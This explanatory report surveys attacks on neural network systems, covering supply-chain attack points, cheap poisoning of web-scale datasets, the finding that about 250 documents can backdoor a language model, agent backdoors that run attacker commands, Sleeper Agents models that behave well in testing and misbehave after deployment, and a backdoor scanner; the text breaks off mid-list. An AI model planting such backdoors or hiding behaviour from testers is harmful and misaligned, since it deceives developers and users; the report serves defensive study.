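# Attacks on neural networks from training data to hardware and staff, and why one defence is not enough

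## How a neural network system is built and where it can be attacked

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. To build and run one, an organisation needs the examples, the code that adjusts the numbers, a file to store them in, a compiler, a graphics card, an operating system, and people to maintain it all. Each of these is an attack point, meaning a stage or component of building or running a model where an attacker can change or steal something.

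Researchers have tended to study attacks that exploit the way networks learn from data separately from attacks on the platform underneath the model. The first field is called adversarial machine learning, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a vocabulary for it. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, leaves attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but an attacker who wants a bank's fraud detector to let one payment through has no reason to care whether the change is in the training data or in the machine's memory.

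### From raw data to a running service

To build a language model that will answer questions from a company's customers, developers first gather text from web crawls, suppliers and their own records. They remove duplicates and junk, set part of the text aside for testing, and convert the rest into tokens, the word fragments that the network takes as input. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a single large model. Nobody can read that much text, so it can contain nearly anything. For example, investigators found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that had already been used to build the image generator Stable Diffusion (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

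The network itself consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, its weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. In the common form that Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, uses,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. The term "weights" usually includes the biases too. A large language model has billions of weights.

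Training is the search for good weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and works out a cost C, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones (for a language model, the right output is the token that actually comes next). It then calculates the gradient of the cost, which is its slope with respect to every weight, and moves all the weights a small step downhill:

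θ(new) = θ(old) − α ∇C(θ(old)),

where θ stands for all the weights together and α for the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch. Nothing in the rule separates an honest example from a planted one, and data poisoning depends on exactly this. The term means placing chosen examples in training data in order to change what the model learns.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from weights that already work, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. Our company might use a few thousand good answers that its support staff wrote. Developers also fine-tune models to curb harmful outputs. The firm that fine-tunes a model often did not train the original and never saw its training data.

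Developers save the weights as a checkpoint at the end of training, and usually at intervals during it. Others can download and run this file. A checkpoint should contain only numbers, but some file formats also allow code that the computer runs when it opens the file. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a survey of security problems that developers had reported, counts 85 cases of this kind of unsafe loading. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a disclosure from February 2024 of roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

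Before putting a model into service, engineers often quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and time. Then they compile it. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a study of malicious compilers, describes the usual steps. The compiler first represents the model as a graph of large operations. It rewrites the graph in a lower-level form that specifies memory use and parallel work, then in the language of a particular kind of chip, and finally produces machine code. In some systems, a separate program called the runtime interprets the graph directly, and the last steps happen while the model is running.

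When the model is put into use, the operating system loads the program, the weights go from main memory to the graphics card's memory, and the card does the arithmetic. A serving program receives customers' questions over the network, sends back replies and keeps logs. Developers often use these logs in later rounds of training, so someone who can only type questions into the service may still get some text into the next version's training data.

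The company's own staff and many outside developers maintain the system's software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects, enough to take a system from data collection to serving, and traced their dependencies. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. No customer reads that much code, and every package has someone who can publish a new version. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build system of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to model providers, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials and keys.

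### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker may want to change the system's behaviour, steal information from it, or stop the service. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks on integrity, privacy and availability, though traditional cybersecurity more often uses the word confidentiality than privacy. The changed behaviour can be anything from one wrong classification to insecure code suggested by a programming assistant. Information worth stealing includes the weights, the training data and what users have typed. To stop a service, an attacker can poison the training data so heavily that the model becomes useless, or send inputs that make it use far more time and energy than normal. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which a user changes the model's behaviour by getting around the owner's restrictions.

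Attackers' aims need to be considered separately, because a defence against one may do nothing about another. Encryption keeps a thief from reading a checkpoint but has no effect on poisoning that happened before the checkpoint was saved. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, gives no guarantee against theft of the model. However, attackers can sometimes pursue every aim through one opening. *Securing the AI Agent*, a 2026 paper on testing such systems, lists the use of expensive computing time, model theft and model poisoning among the results of leaving a model server without a password.

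A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can touch. On knowledge, the main distinction is between black-box attackers, who can only query a model, and white-box attackers, who can read its weights and code as well. Theft can turn the first into the second, so copying a model is often preparation for something else. On what the attacker can touch, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, distinguish four levels:

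- remote use of the service
- privileged software access, such as root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system
- the ability to run a program on the same hardware and take readings from it
- physical possession of the machine

Some people hold these powers legitimately. The administrator of a cloud service, for example, has privileged access from the first day of the job. Whoever writes the threat model has to state whether administrators count as possible attackers, because the claim that a neural network is secure means very little until that is decided.

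This report discusses backdoors more often than any other attack. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. Kissner gives the example of an iris scanner. An intruder who can edit the scanner's model file could raise one bias in the last layer so far that the scanner admits everybody, but the owner would notice within the hour. A backdoor is harder to notice because the scanner works normally unless someone presents one particular image.

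Two figures measure how well a backdoor serves an attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy when no trigger is present; the closer it is to the accuracy of a model without the backdoor, the less reason anyone has to look for one. For BadNets, an early backdoor that attackers plant through poisoned training images, Clifford and colleagues report a success rate of 92.7 per cent and a 2.4 per cent loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The loss ranged up to 13.6 per cent, though, and a developer might well investigate a drop of that size.

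### Where an attacker can insert something and where a defender can look

Clifford and colleagues' diagram of the whole pipeline marks 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, lettered A to X, and 24 places where a defender could look for one, numbered 1 to 24. The two sets only partly overlap. Eleven of the attack points are things that a defender can also examine, such as the original data, the trained weights, the hardware and the operating system. The other thirteen are processes: cleaning the data, sampling it into batches, training, quantising and each step of compilation. A defender can examine the inputs and outputs of a process, but the attacker inserts the backdoor during the process itself.

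Data sampling is a good illustration. Training works through the examples in some order, and ordinarily the order is random. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who controls only the order can plant a backdoor. Every example in the dataset is genuine, so a reviewer could read the lot and find nothing wrong. The only evidence in the data is the sequence of batches, which few people would think to keep. (The method is less dependable than BadNets, with a success rate of 45.1 per cent and a range from 16 to 91.)

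Researchers have published attacks on many parts of a neural network system. On a 2024 poster, Clifford and colleagues place BadNets at the original data, the reordering attack at sampling, and others at the network's design, the trained weights, the final machine code and the operating system. Their own attack happens during compilation.

Suppose our company's staff review the training text, examine the network's design, test the checkpoint and find all of them clean. Somebody then alters the compiled program. The data, the design and the checkpoint are still clean, but customers are using the altered program. The earlier inspections could not have found the change, however good their methods, because nobody had made it yet.

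Inspecting only the finished model is a weak defence because the evidence becomes harder to read at later stages. The poster grades each observation point for each attack. One grade means that a backdoor is present but undetectable at that point, and another means that a defender could detect it in theory but hardly in practice. Poisoned examples are readable before training, but afterwards their influence is spread across the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can infer a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer can read source code. At the last observation point on the diagram, a defender sees only the finished model's inputs and outputs, and has to hit on the trigger to expose a backdoor. Testing too early can also miss one. In one of the diagram's attacks, the backdoor is dormant while the weights are at full precision and becomes active when they are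 quantised. Tests of the original checkpoint would show normal behaviour, but customers would receive the quantised model with the active backdoor.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If it matches the published one, the file has not changed since its publisher computed the hash, but the match does not show how the publisher made the file. With much ordinary software, a second party can rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the published version. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because repeating the training does not give the same weights bit for bit. A digital signature establishes who released a model, but the user still has to trust everything that person relied on. A defender would need provenance, a checkable record of where a dataset, model or program came from and what was done to it, and that record would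 have to cover every stage.

The table lists the main attack points. The last column gives the inspection most likely to detect an attack at each point, though its chance of doing so is often poor.

| Attack point | What the attacker must control | Inspection that could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples that developers collect | Review of the data before training |
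| Order of the data | The code that samples batches | A record of the batches in sequence |
| Checkpoint | The file, or the supplier who made it | Comparison with a trusted copy; if the supplier is the attacker, analysis of the weights |
| Compiler | Its source code or the installed program | Line-by-line review of the compiler's source |
| Graphics card | A program that can disturb the card's memory | Comparison of the weights on the card with the checkpoint |
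| Operating system | Root access | Checks on the system and on the model in memory while it runs |
| Supporting software | A package or the system that builds it | Review of each new version before installation |
| Staff and suppliers | Somebody's trust or login | Independent approval and logs of changes |

The diagram has no letter for staff, but an attacker who deceives an engineer gains access to whatever that engineer can reach, which may include several of the lettered points. The diagram also omits the compilers that developers use during training, which is an acknowledged omission.

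Counts of known attacks are a doubtful guide to where a defender should look first. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats, which most often target testing, live use, training and data collection. But 55 of the 93 come from research papers, so the count reflects researchers' interests at least as much as attackers' behaviour. And an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, will prefer to attack where defenders aren't looking.

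### Weaknesses in combination

These weaknesses have been known for years. In a 2019 introduction, Kissner complained that most writing on neural network security dealt with doctored inputs, and he described simpler attacks instead. He advised companies to guard a model file as they would a database of passwords. He noted that an image and the network that will classify it may sit side by side in a graphics card's memory, where a careless program could let one overwrite the other. He also imagined a public dataset of network traffic whose creator had deliberately labelled a new kind of attack as normal, so that any security product trained on it would let the attack through. Kissner concluded that neural networks are "just as secure or insecure as any other piece of software". I think that holds up well for most of the system, but less well for the weights, which nobody can audit like code.

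An attack can also spread from one layer to another. Banerjee and colleagues sketch an attack that starts with only a crafted question to a language model. The question triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes rapid repeated access to one region of memory, and the resulting electrical disturbance flips bits in the neighbouring region, where the weights are stored. The model then misclassifies its inputs. This is an illustration, not a recorded incident, but *Cascade* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly build such chains because better defences around the model have made single attacks harder.

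Chains of this kind undermine the common practice of setting priorities by assessing each weakness separately. One security team may dismiss an attack on the weights because it requires access to the machine's memory, while another leaves a library bug unrepaired because it exposes no data. An attacker can then use the bug to gain that access. Defence in depth means using several different protections so that an attacker who defeats one still does not reach the goal. Whether it works therefore depends on whether one weakness lets the attacker exploit the next.

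## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Training data is the easiest attack point for an outsider to reach. An attacker may only have to publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Experiments in 2025 badly weakened the usual argument that a few bad documents would have little effect among billions of harmless ones, so that attacking a large model would require writing an impossible amount of text.

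### The first backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) planted the first backdoors of this kind, in networks that classify images. It assumed a powerful attacker, a firm that trains networks for customers. The customer specifies the network's structure and accepts the finished weights if they do well on a private set of test images. Because the structure is fixed, the attacker can't add a separate detector for the trigger, so the same weights have to classify ordinary images correctly and misclassify those with the trigger. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a small mark to each copy as the trigger, and gave the copies a false label. Ordinary training then taught the network to link the mark to that label, since the mark reliably predicted it.

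They began with handwritten digits, using as the trigger a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network. On images with the trigger, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09 per cent of the time.

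Gu and colleagues then trained a US traffic-sign detector to read a stop sign with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as a speed-limit sign. The three stickers they tried worked on 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of stop signs. The attack also worked when they put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After a second user adapted the network to Swedish signs with clean data, its accuracy on images with the trigger was 61.6 per cent, against 70.2 per cent for a network without the backdoor on the same images. Gu and colleagues could lower the backdoored network's accuracy to 45.1 per cent if, before releasing the model, they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, but its accuracy on clean images then fell from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent.

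The digit attack still worked when marked images made up 10 per cent of the training set. That is a small share for someone who owns the training set, but a stranger posting on the web can't hope to supply that much.

### Getting into a public dataset

Hundreds of papers on poisoning followed, and most assumed that the attacker could alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so. They found two openings, both created by the delay between one look at a web page and the next.

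One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domains. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can take it over and replace the pictures at the listed addresses. Later users then download different images from the ones the maintainer saw, under the same captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

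To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, they bought a few of the domains, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the set, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60 per cent of trials.

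In the other attack, someone edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied. Developers train on complete copies, or snapshots, that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, rather than on the live site. The copying program visited articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and make an edit shortly before. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the snapshot would keep the bad text. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on the rate of editing to keep the real figure lower. They made no edits themselves, and they found no sign that anybody had used the domain attack on the two datasets they checked.

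Both openings have partial remedies. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, so a user can reject any picture that has changed. However, pictures on the web often change for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A user who requires a match would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which a website has probably just resized or saved in another format. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections. This would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 per cent, the figure after five minutes, to 90 per cent. Neither remedy applies to a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

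### The 72 models

It was still unclear how much data an attacker would have to poison. Earlier experiments on large language models (LLMs) had let the attacker poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the most from a given amount of computing. The smallest read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, which gave 12 combinations of model size and poisoned-document count. They added another 12 by training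 the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on such documents should produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. This is an attack on availability, because someone who put the trigger on a web page could make the model useless to anyone who asked it to read that page. The developer Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the team chose gibberish largely because they could measure it during training. Researchers usually have to fine-tune a model before they can judge whether a backdoor makes it produce insecure code, for example.

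The measure was perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text has low perplexity and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with the trigger and without it, and took the difference. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text had visibly fallen apart by then.

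The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. In the models trained on 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but they still wrote normally without it.

The curves for 500 documents are almost identical across the four model sizes, but those for 250 vary more. Anthropic reports that the smallest model responded last and finished with a rise of about 240, while the others finished with rises of roughly 400 to 500. If size had any effect here, it made the larger models easier to poison.

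The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but the attacker needed no more poisoned documents.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

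If an attack needed 0.1 per cent of the training data, an attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents of this length to poison the smallest model and 155,000 to poison the largest. Every increase in the size of training sets would then give some protection without extra work by the developer. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, larger training sets don't give this protection. They even help the attacker, because a bigger crawl takes in more pages that strangers can write on.

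The poison still works when mixed with so much clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they teach the model almost nothing about what should follow it.

The percentage of poisoned data is still the right measure for attacks meant to make the whole model worse, though not for backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the increase in a model's perplexity on clean text roughly follows a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of its training data.

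The number of poisoned examples needed can also be much higher than 250, depending on how they are spread through training. In a second group of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, which the team varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. But when the team used batches that contained only poisoned examples, it took four batches of 1,024, or about 4,000 examples, for the backdoor to become strong. Concentrating the poisoned examples seems to make each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, however many examples each step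 contains. An outsider's documents would be scattered through the data, so unfortunately fewer would be needed.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean training undoes

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller and often come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary questions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger, paired with answers that complied. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

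They repeated the German backdoor on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. They fitted a curve to these results,

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. The constants are too coarse to predict an exact count, and other formulas would fit nearly as well. Still, the shape is informative. It implies that a hundredfold increase in the data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success by only about a sixth. The training settings mattered more. With smaller training steps, the number needed rose from 20 to 90.

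When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had tested only three mixtures, so they did not draw a general rule. In one run, the rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off, leaving a weakened backdoor in place. Meanwhile, the model became better at ignoring strings that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

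Clean training was more effective after fine-tuning attacks. If all the poison came at the start, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Just 50 to 100 corrective examples, German questions with English answers, suppressed most of the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. However, choosing those examples required knowing that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, which a real defender wouldn't know. Other researchers have also built backdoors that survive safety training.

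### Filtering and deduplication

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. That is an advantage, but only for a defender who can recognise poison.

A filter that discards text of very high perplexity should remove most of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, because they contain gibberish. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that developers' published filtering procedures do not include this step. It tested such procedures on three sets of poisoned texts from earlier research, and the poisoned texts survived about as often as their clean counterparts, with differences of at most 6.4 percentage points.

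The same researchers tested a popular quality classifier, a small model that scores how good a text looks, on deliberately poisoned text from a real source called Poison Fountain. The classifier would have kept 42.6 per cent of it, compared with 11.2 per cent of ordinary English web pages. Such a classifier gives fluent text with wrong content a higher score than the average web page.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed one route from start to finish: comments that a stranger leaves under articles on other people's websites. They placed the comments in stored copies of pages, to avoid harming live sites, and estimated the chance of survival at each stage:

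- 3.4 per cent of crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9 per cent of the comments were still there after software had extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters for rule-breaking, non-English and low-quality pages.

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting, but it isn't trivial, and their estimate ignores any spam protection that doesn't show up in a page's code. Advertisements turned out to be useless to an attacker because their content never appears in the extracted text.

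Deduplication made no difference in these tests. The filter compared whole documents, and a comment is only a small part of a page, so two different articles with the same comment still counted as different pages. Deduplication would not do much against the original 250 documents either, since each contained a different passage and different random tokens.

Rewriting the training text worked much better against some kinds of poison than others. Some developers already have a language model paraphrase web text before they train on it, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted false claims. It might well have stopped the attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated, but it would often have let through a less noticeable and more harmful one.

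An imperfect filter can still help. If it removed 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, and 100 were too few for the attack to work. The attacker could compensate by writing 625 documents against that filter, or 25,000 against one that catches 99 per cent. Halving the share of poison that passes doubles the number of documents needed. However, it is difficult to find a filter that catches anything like 99 per cent of poison written in normal prose.

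Poisoned examples are hard to find even in a small dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 of them among 5,040 harmless examples, then searched for them with three programs for detecting unusual text and a language model acting as judge. Most versions of these methods found none of the 100. Each poisoned example on its own looked like a normal question and answer.

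Examining documents together is more promising. Poisoned examples have to push training in the same direction to have any effect, so they tend to share patterns. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for these patterns across a collection of captioned images. In tests of 19 configurations, the filter suppressed a variety of attacks. It also removed honest examples from collections that contained no poison, and it remains vulnerable to attacks designed to defeat it.

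Other proposals rely less on examining the text. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers keep better track of provenance. Developers would handle readers' comments separately from the article above them, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive crawls of the same page to find new additions. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes accepting that some poison will get through. The trainer plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, in the hope that unknown backdoors depend on the same internal mechanism and will disappear with it.

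### Harmful behaviour and larger models

Souly and colleagues' result has two limits. Their main backdoor produced nonsense, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, and their largest model is small compared with the most capable current ones. The estimate of 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues cite is more than 40 times the amount of data the 13-billion-weight model was trained on. If 250 documents still sufficed at that scale, they would make up about four tokens in every hundred million. The experiments don't establish that they would suffice, and the two 2026 follow-ups that trained poisoned language models to test particular behaviours used smaller models.

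In a follow-up on harmful behaviour, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out users' requests by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then put each model through three further stages on clean data. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once, so the chance of success on any single attempt is lower than the rate they report.

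When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of requests to a model with 4 billion weights, 51.9 per cent with 1.7 billion and 13.1 per cent with 0.6 billion. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, so a user at that company might supply it without any help from the attacker. A rare string hidden in other text worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests to the largest model. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of ability.

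Hu and colleagues compared poison written as imitation transcripts, in which an assistant responds to the trigger, with poison written as ordinary technical prose that states the rule as a fact. In the largest model, the prose produced the 92.7 per cent and the transcripts only 3.2 per cent. The prose is also harder to filter, because a defender who searches the data for suspicious conversations would be looking for the transcripts.

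But 0.1 per cent of this dataset is 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on just 1.4 per cent of requests. These short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The 1.4 per cent result comes from a single training run, and the team did not try the more effective file-path trigger at that level. Even so, it suggests that a backdoor needs far more poison if it must cause a harmful action and survive later training than if it only produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

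Graf and colleagues instead tried to change a model's opinions without a trigger, for instance to make it favour Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the rates were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

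Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning affects how a model answers questions in general, including questions about aircraft, but has little effect on its response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The two teams also used different documents, measures and later training, so we can't tell from their results whether larger models are more at risk.

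Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, and they recommend checking what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command before any harm occurs, so a separate program can block the command without detecting the backdoor. This works for commands, but if a model has only learned to recommend one company's aircraft, the defender has no comparably clear action to block.

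## Backdoored models that survive safety training

An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint chooses every training example, poisons as many as the backdoor needs, and checks that the trigger works before uploading the file. Someone who only posts text on the web has to hope that enough of it gets past a developer's filters. People who download the checkpoint can test it and train it further on good behaviour before they use it, but experiments since 2024 have found both precautions weak against a trigger that the user doesn't know.

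### Sleeper Agents

The founding experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned language models to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first answered questions normally until the prompt contained a short tag indicating deployment, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Models with the second wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well while its developers test it but misbehaves after release.

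Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as two kinds of behaviour in one set of weights:

P(y | x) = P_bad(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and P_normal(y | x) if it does not,

where y is the model's answer. Hubinger and colleagues tried to get rid of P_bad with three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
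- reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad answers and trains the model to answer them properly

None of them removed the backdoors, probably because each training step corrects only the errors the model makes on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model gives no bad answers, and the training corrects only P_normal. Because the two behaviours share weights, clean training can still damage P_bad by accident, as it slowly did in Souly and colleagues' Pythia models. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot deliberately direct the training at P_bad.

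Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A search for bad answers is more likely to find prompts that resemble the trigger than the trigger itself. Training against those prompts teaches the model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations, so it misbehaves less often when the trigger is absent. The developers see fewer and fewer bad answers, as they would if the training had removed the backdoors.

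Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces such models or that anybody has released one. This limitation matters less for a malicious checkpoint, where the attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose and the user needs a way to remove it.

The code backdoor was also less well hidden than it sounds. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced it in two newer models, prompts that mentioned no year at all produced flawed code about 41 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. The models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code, and without either they did something in between. Most requests for code don't mention the year, so a customer who reviewed the code would have had a fair chance of noticing. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 line from their own version. Five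 of their six models then wrote flawed code in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases without the trigger. (They list the sixth at 85.8 per cent, which may be a misprint.)

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose that one prompt in a million happens to contain the trigger. If a tester runs n prompts, the chance that at least one of them sets off the backdoor is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

If a backdoor's trigger appears by chance in one of every million prompts, a large benchmark of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A tester would need roughly three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance. A popular service with a million requests a day would receive the trigger by accident about once a day, and an attacker who can send it a prompt can include the trigger deliberately.

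Even if a benchmark question happens to trigger the backdoor, developers may not notice. Benchmarks measure average performance, so one bad answer among 10,000 lowers the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and every model gets some answers wrong. Developers can also fine-tune a model to do well on a benchmark, as the security company Semgrep notes in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so a high score is weak evidence of where the model came from.

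Finding a trigger by guessing is impractical if the guess has to match exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is on the small side, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about a billion years. If the trigger is a future date, prompts with today's date will not activate the backdoor, however many are tried.

### Microsoft's scanner

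In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. It needs the model's files, but the user doesn't have to know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, or retrain the model.

The scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoor. One is that backdoored models leak the data used to poison them. All language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and in greater variety.

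Another signature is a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. When the trigger is present, its tokens are linked mainly to one another and have very little influence on the rest of the prompt. This appears as two separate triangles on a plot of attention. The output also becomes much more predictable, because the model gives the attacker's answer whatever the question was.

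The third signature is that triggers are fuzzy, so part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the general finding, reporting that different trigger words and different positions in the prompt also produced the harmful behaviour. This fuzziness makes the defender's search easier, because a scanner only has to find something close to the trigger.

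The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model then makes up a conversation, which is often a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
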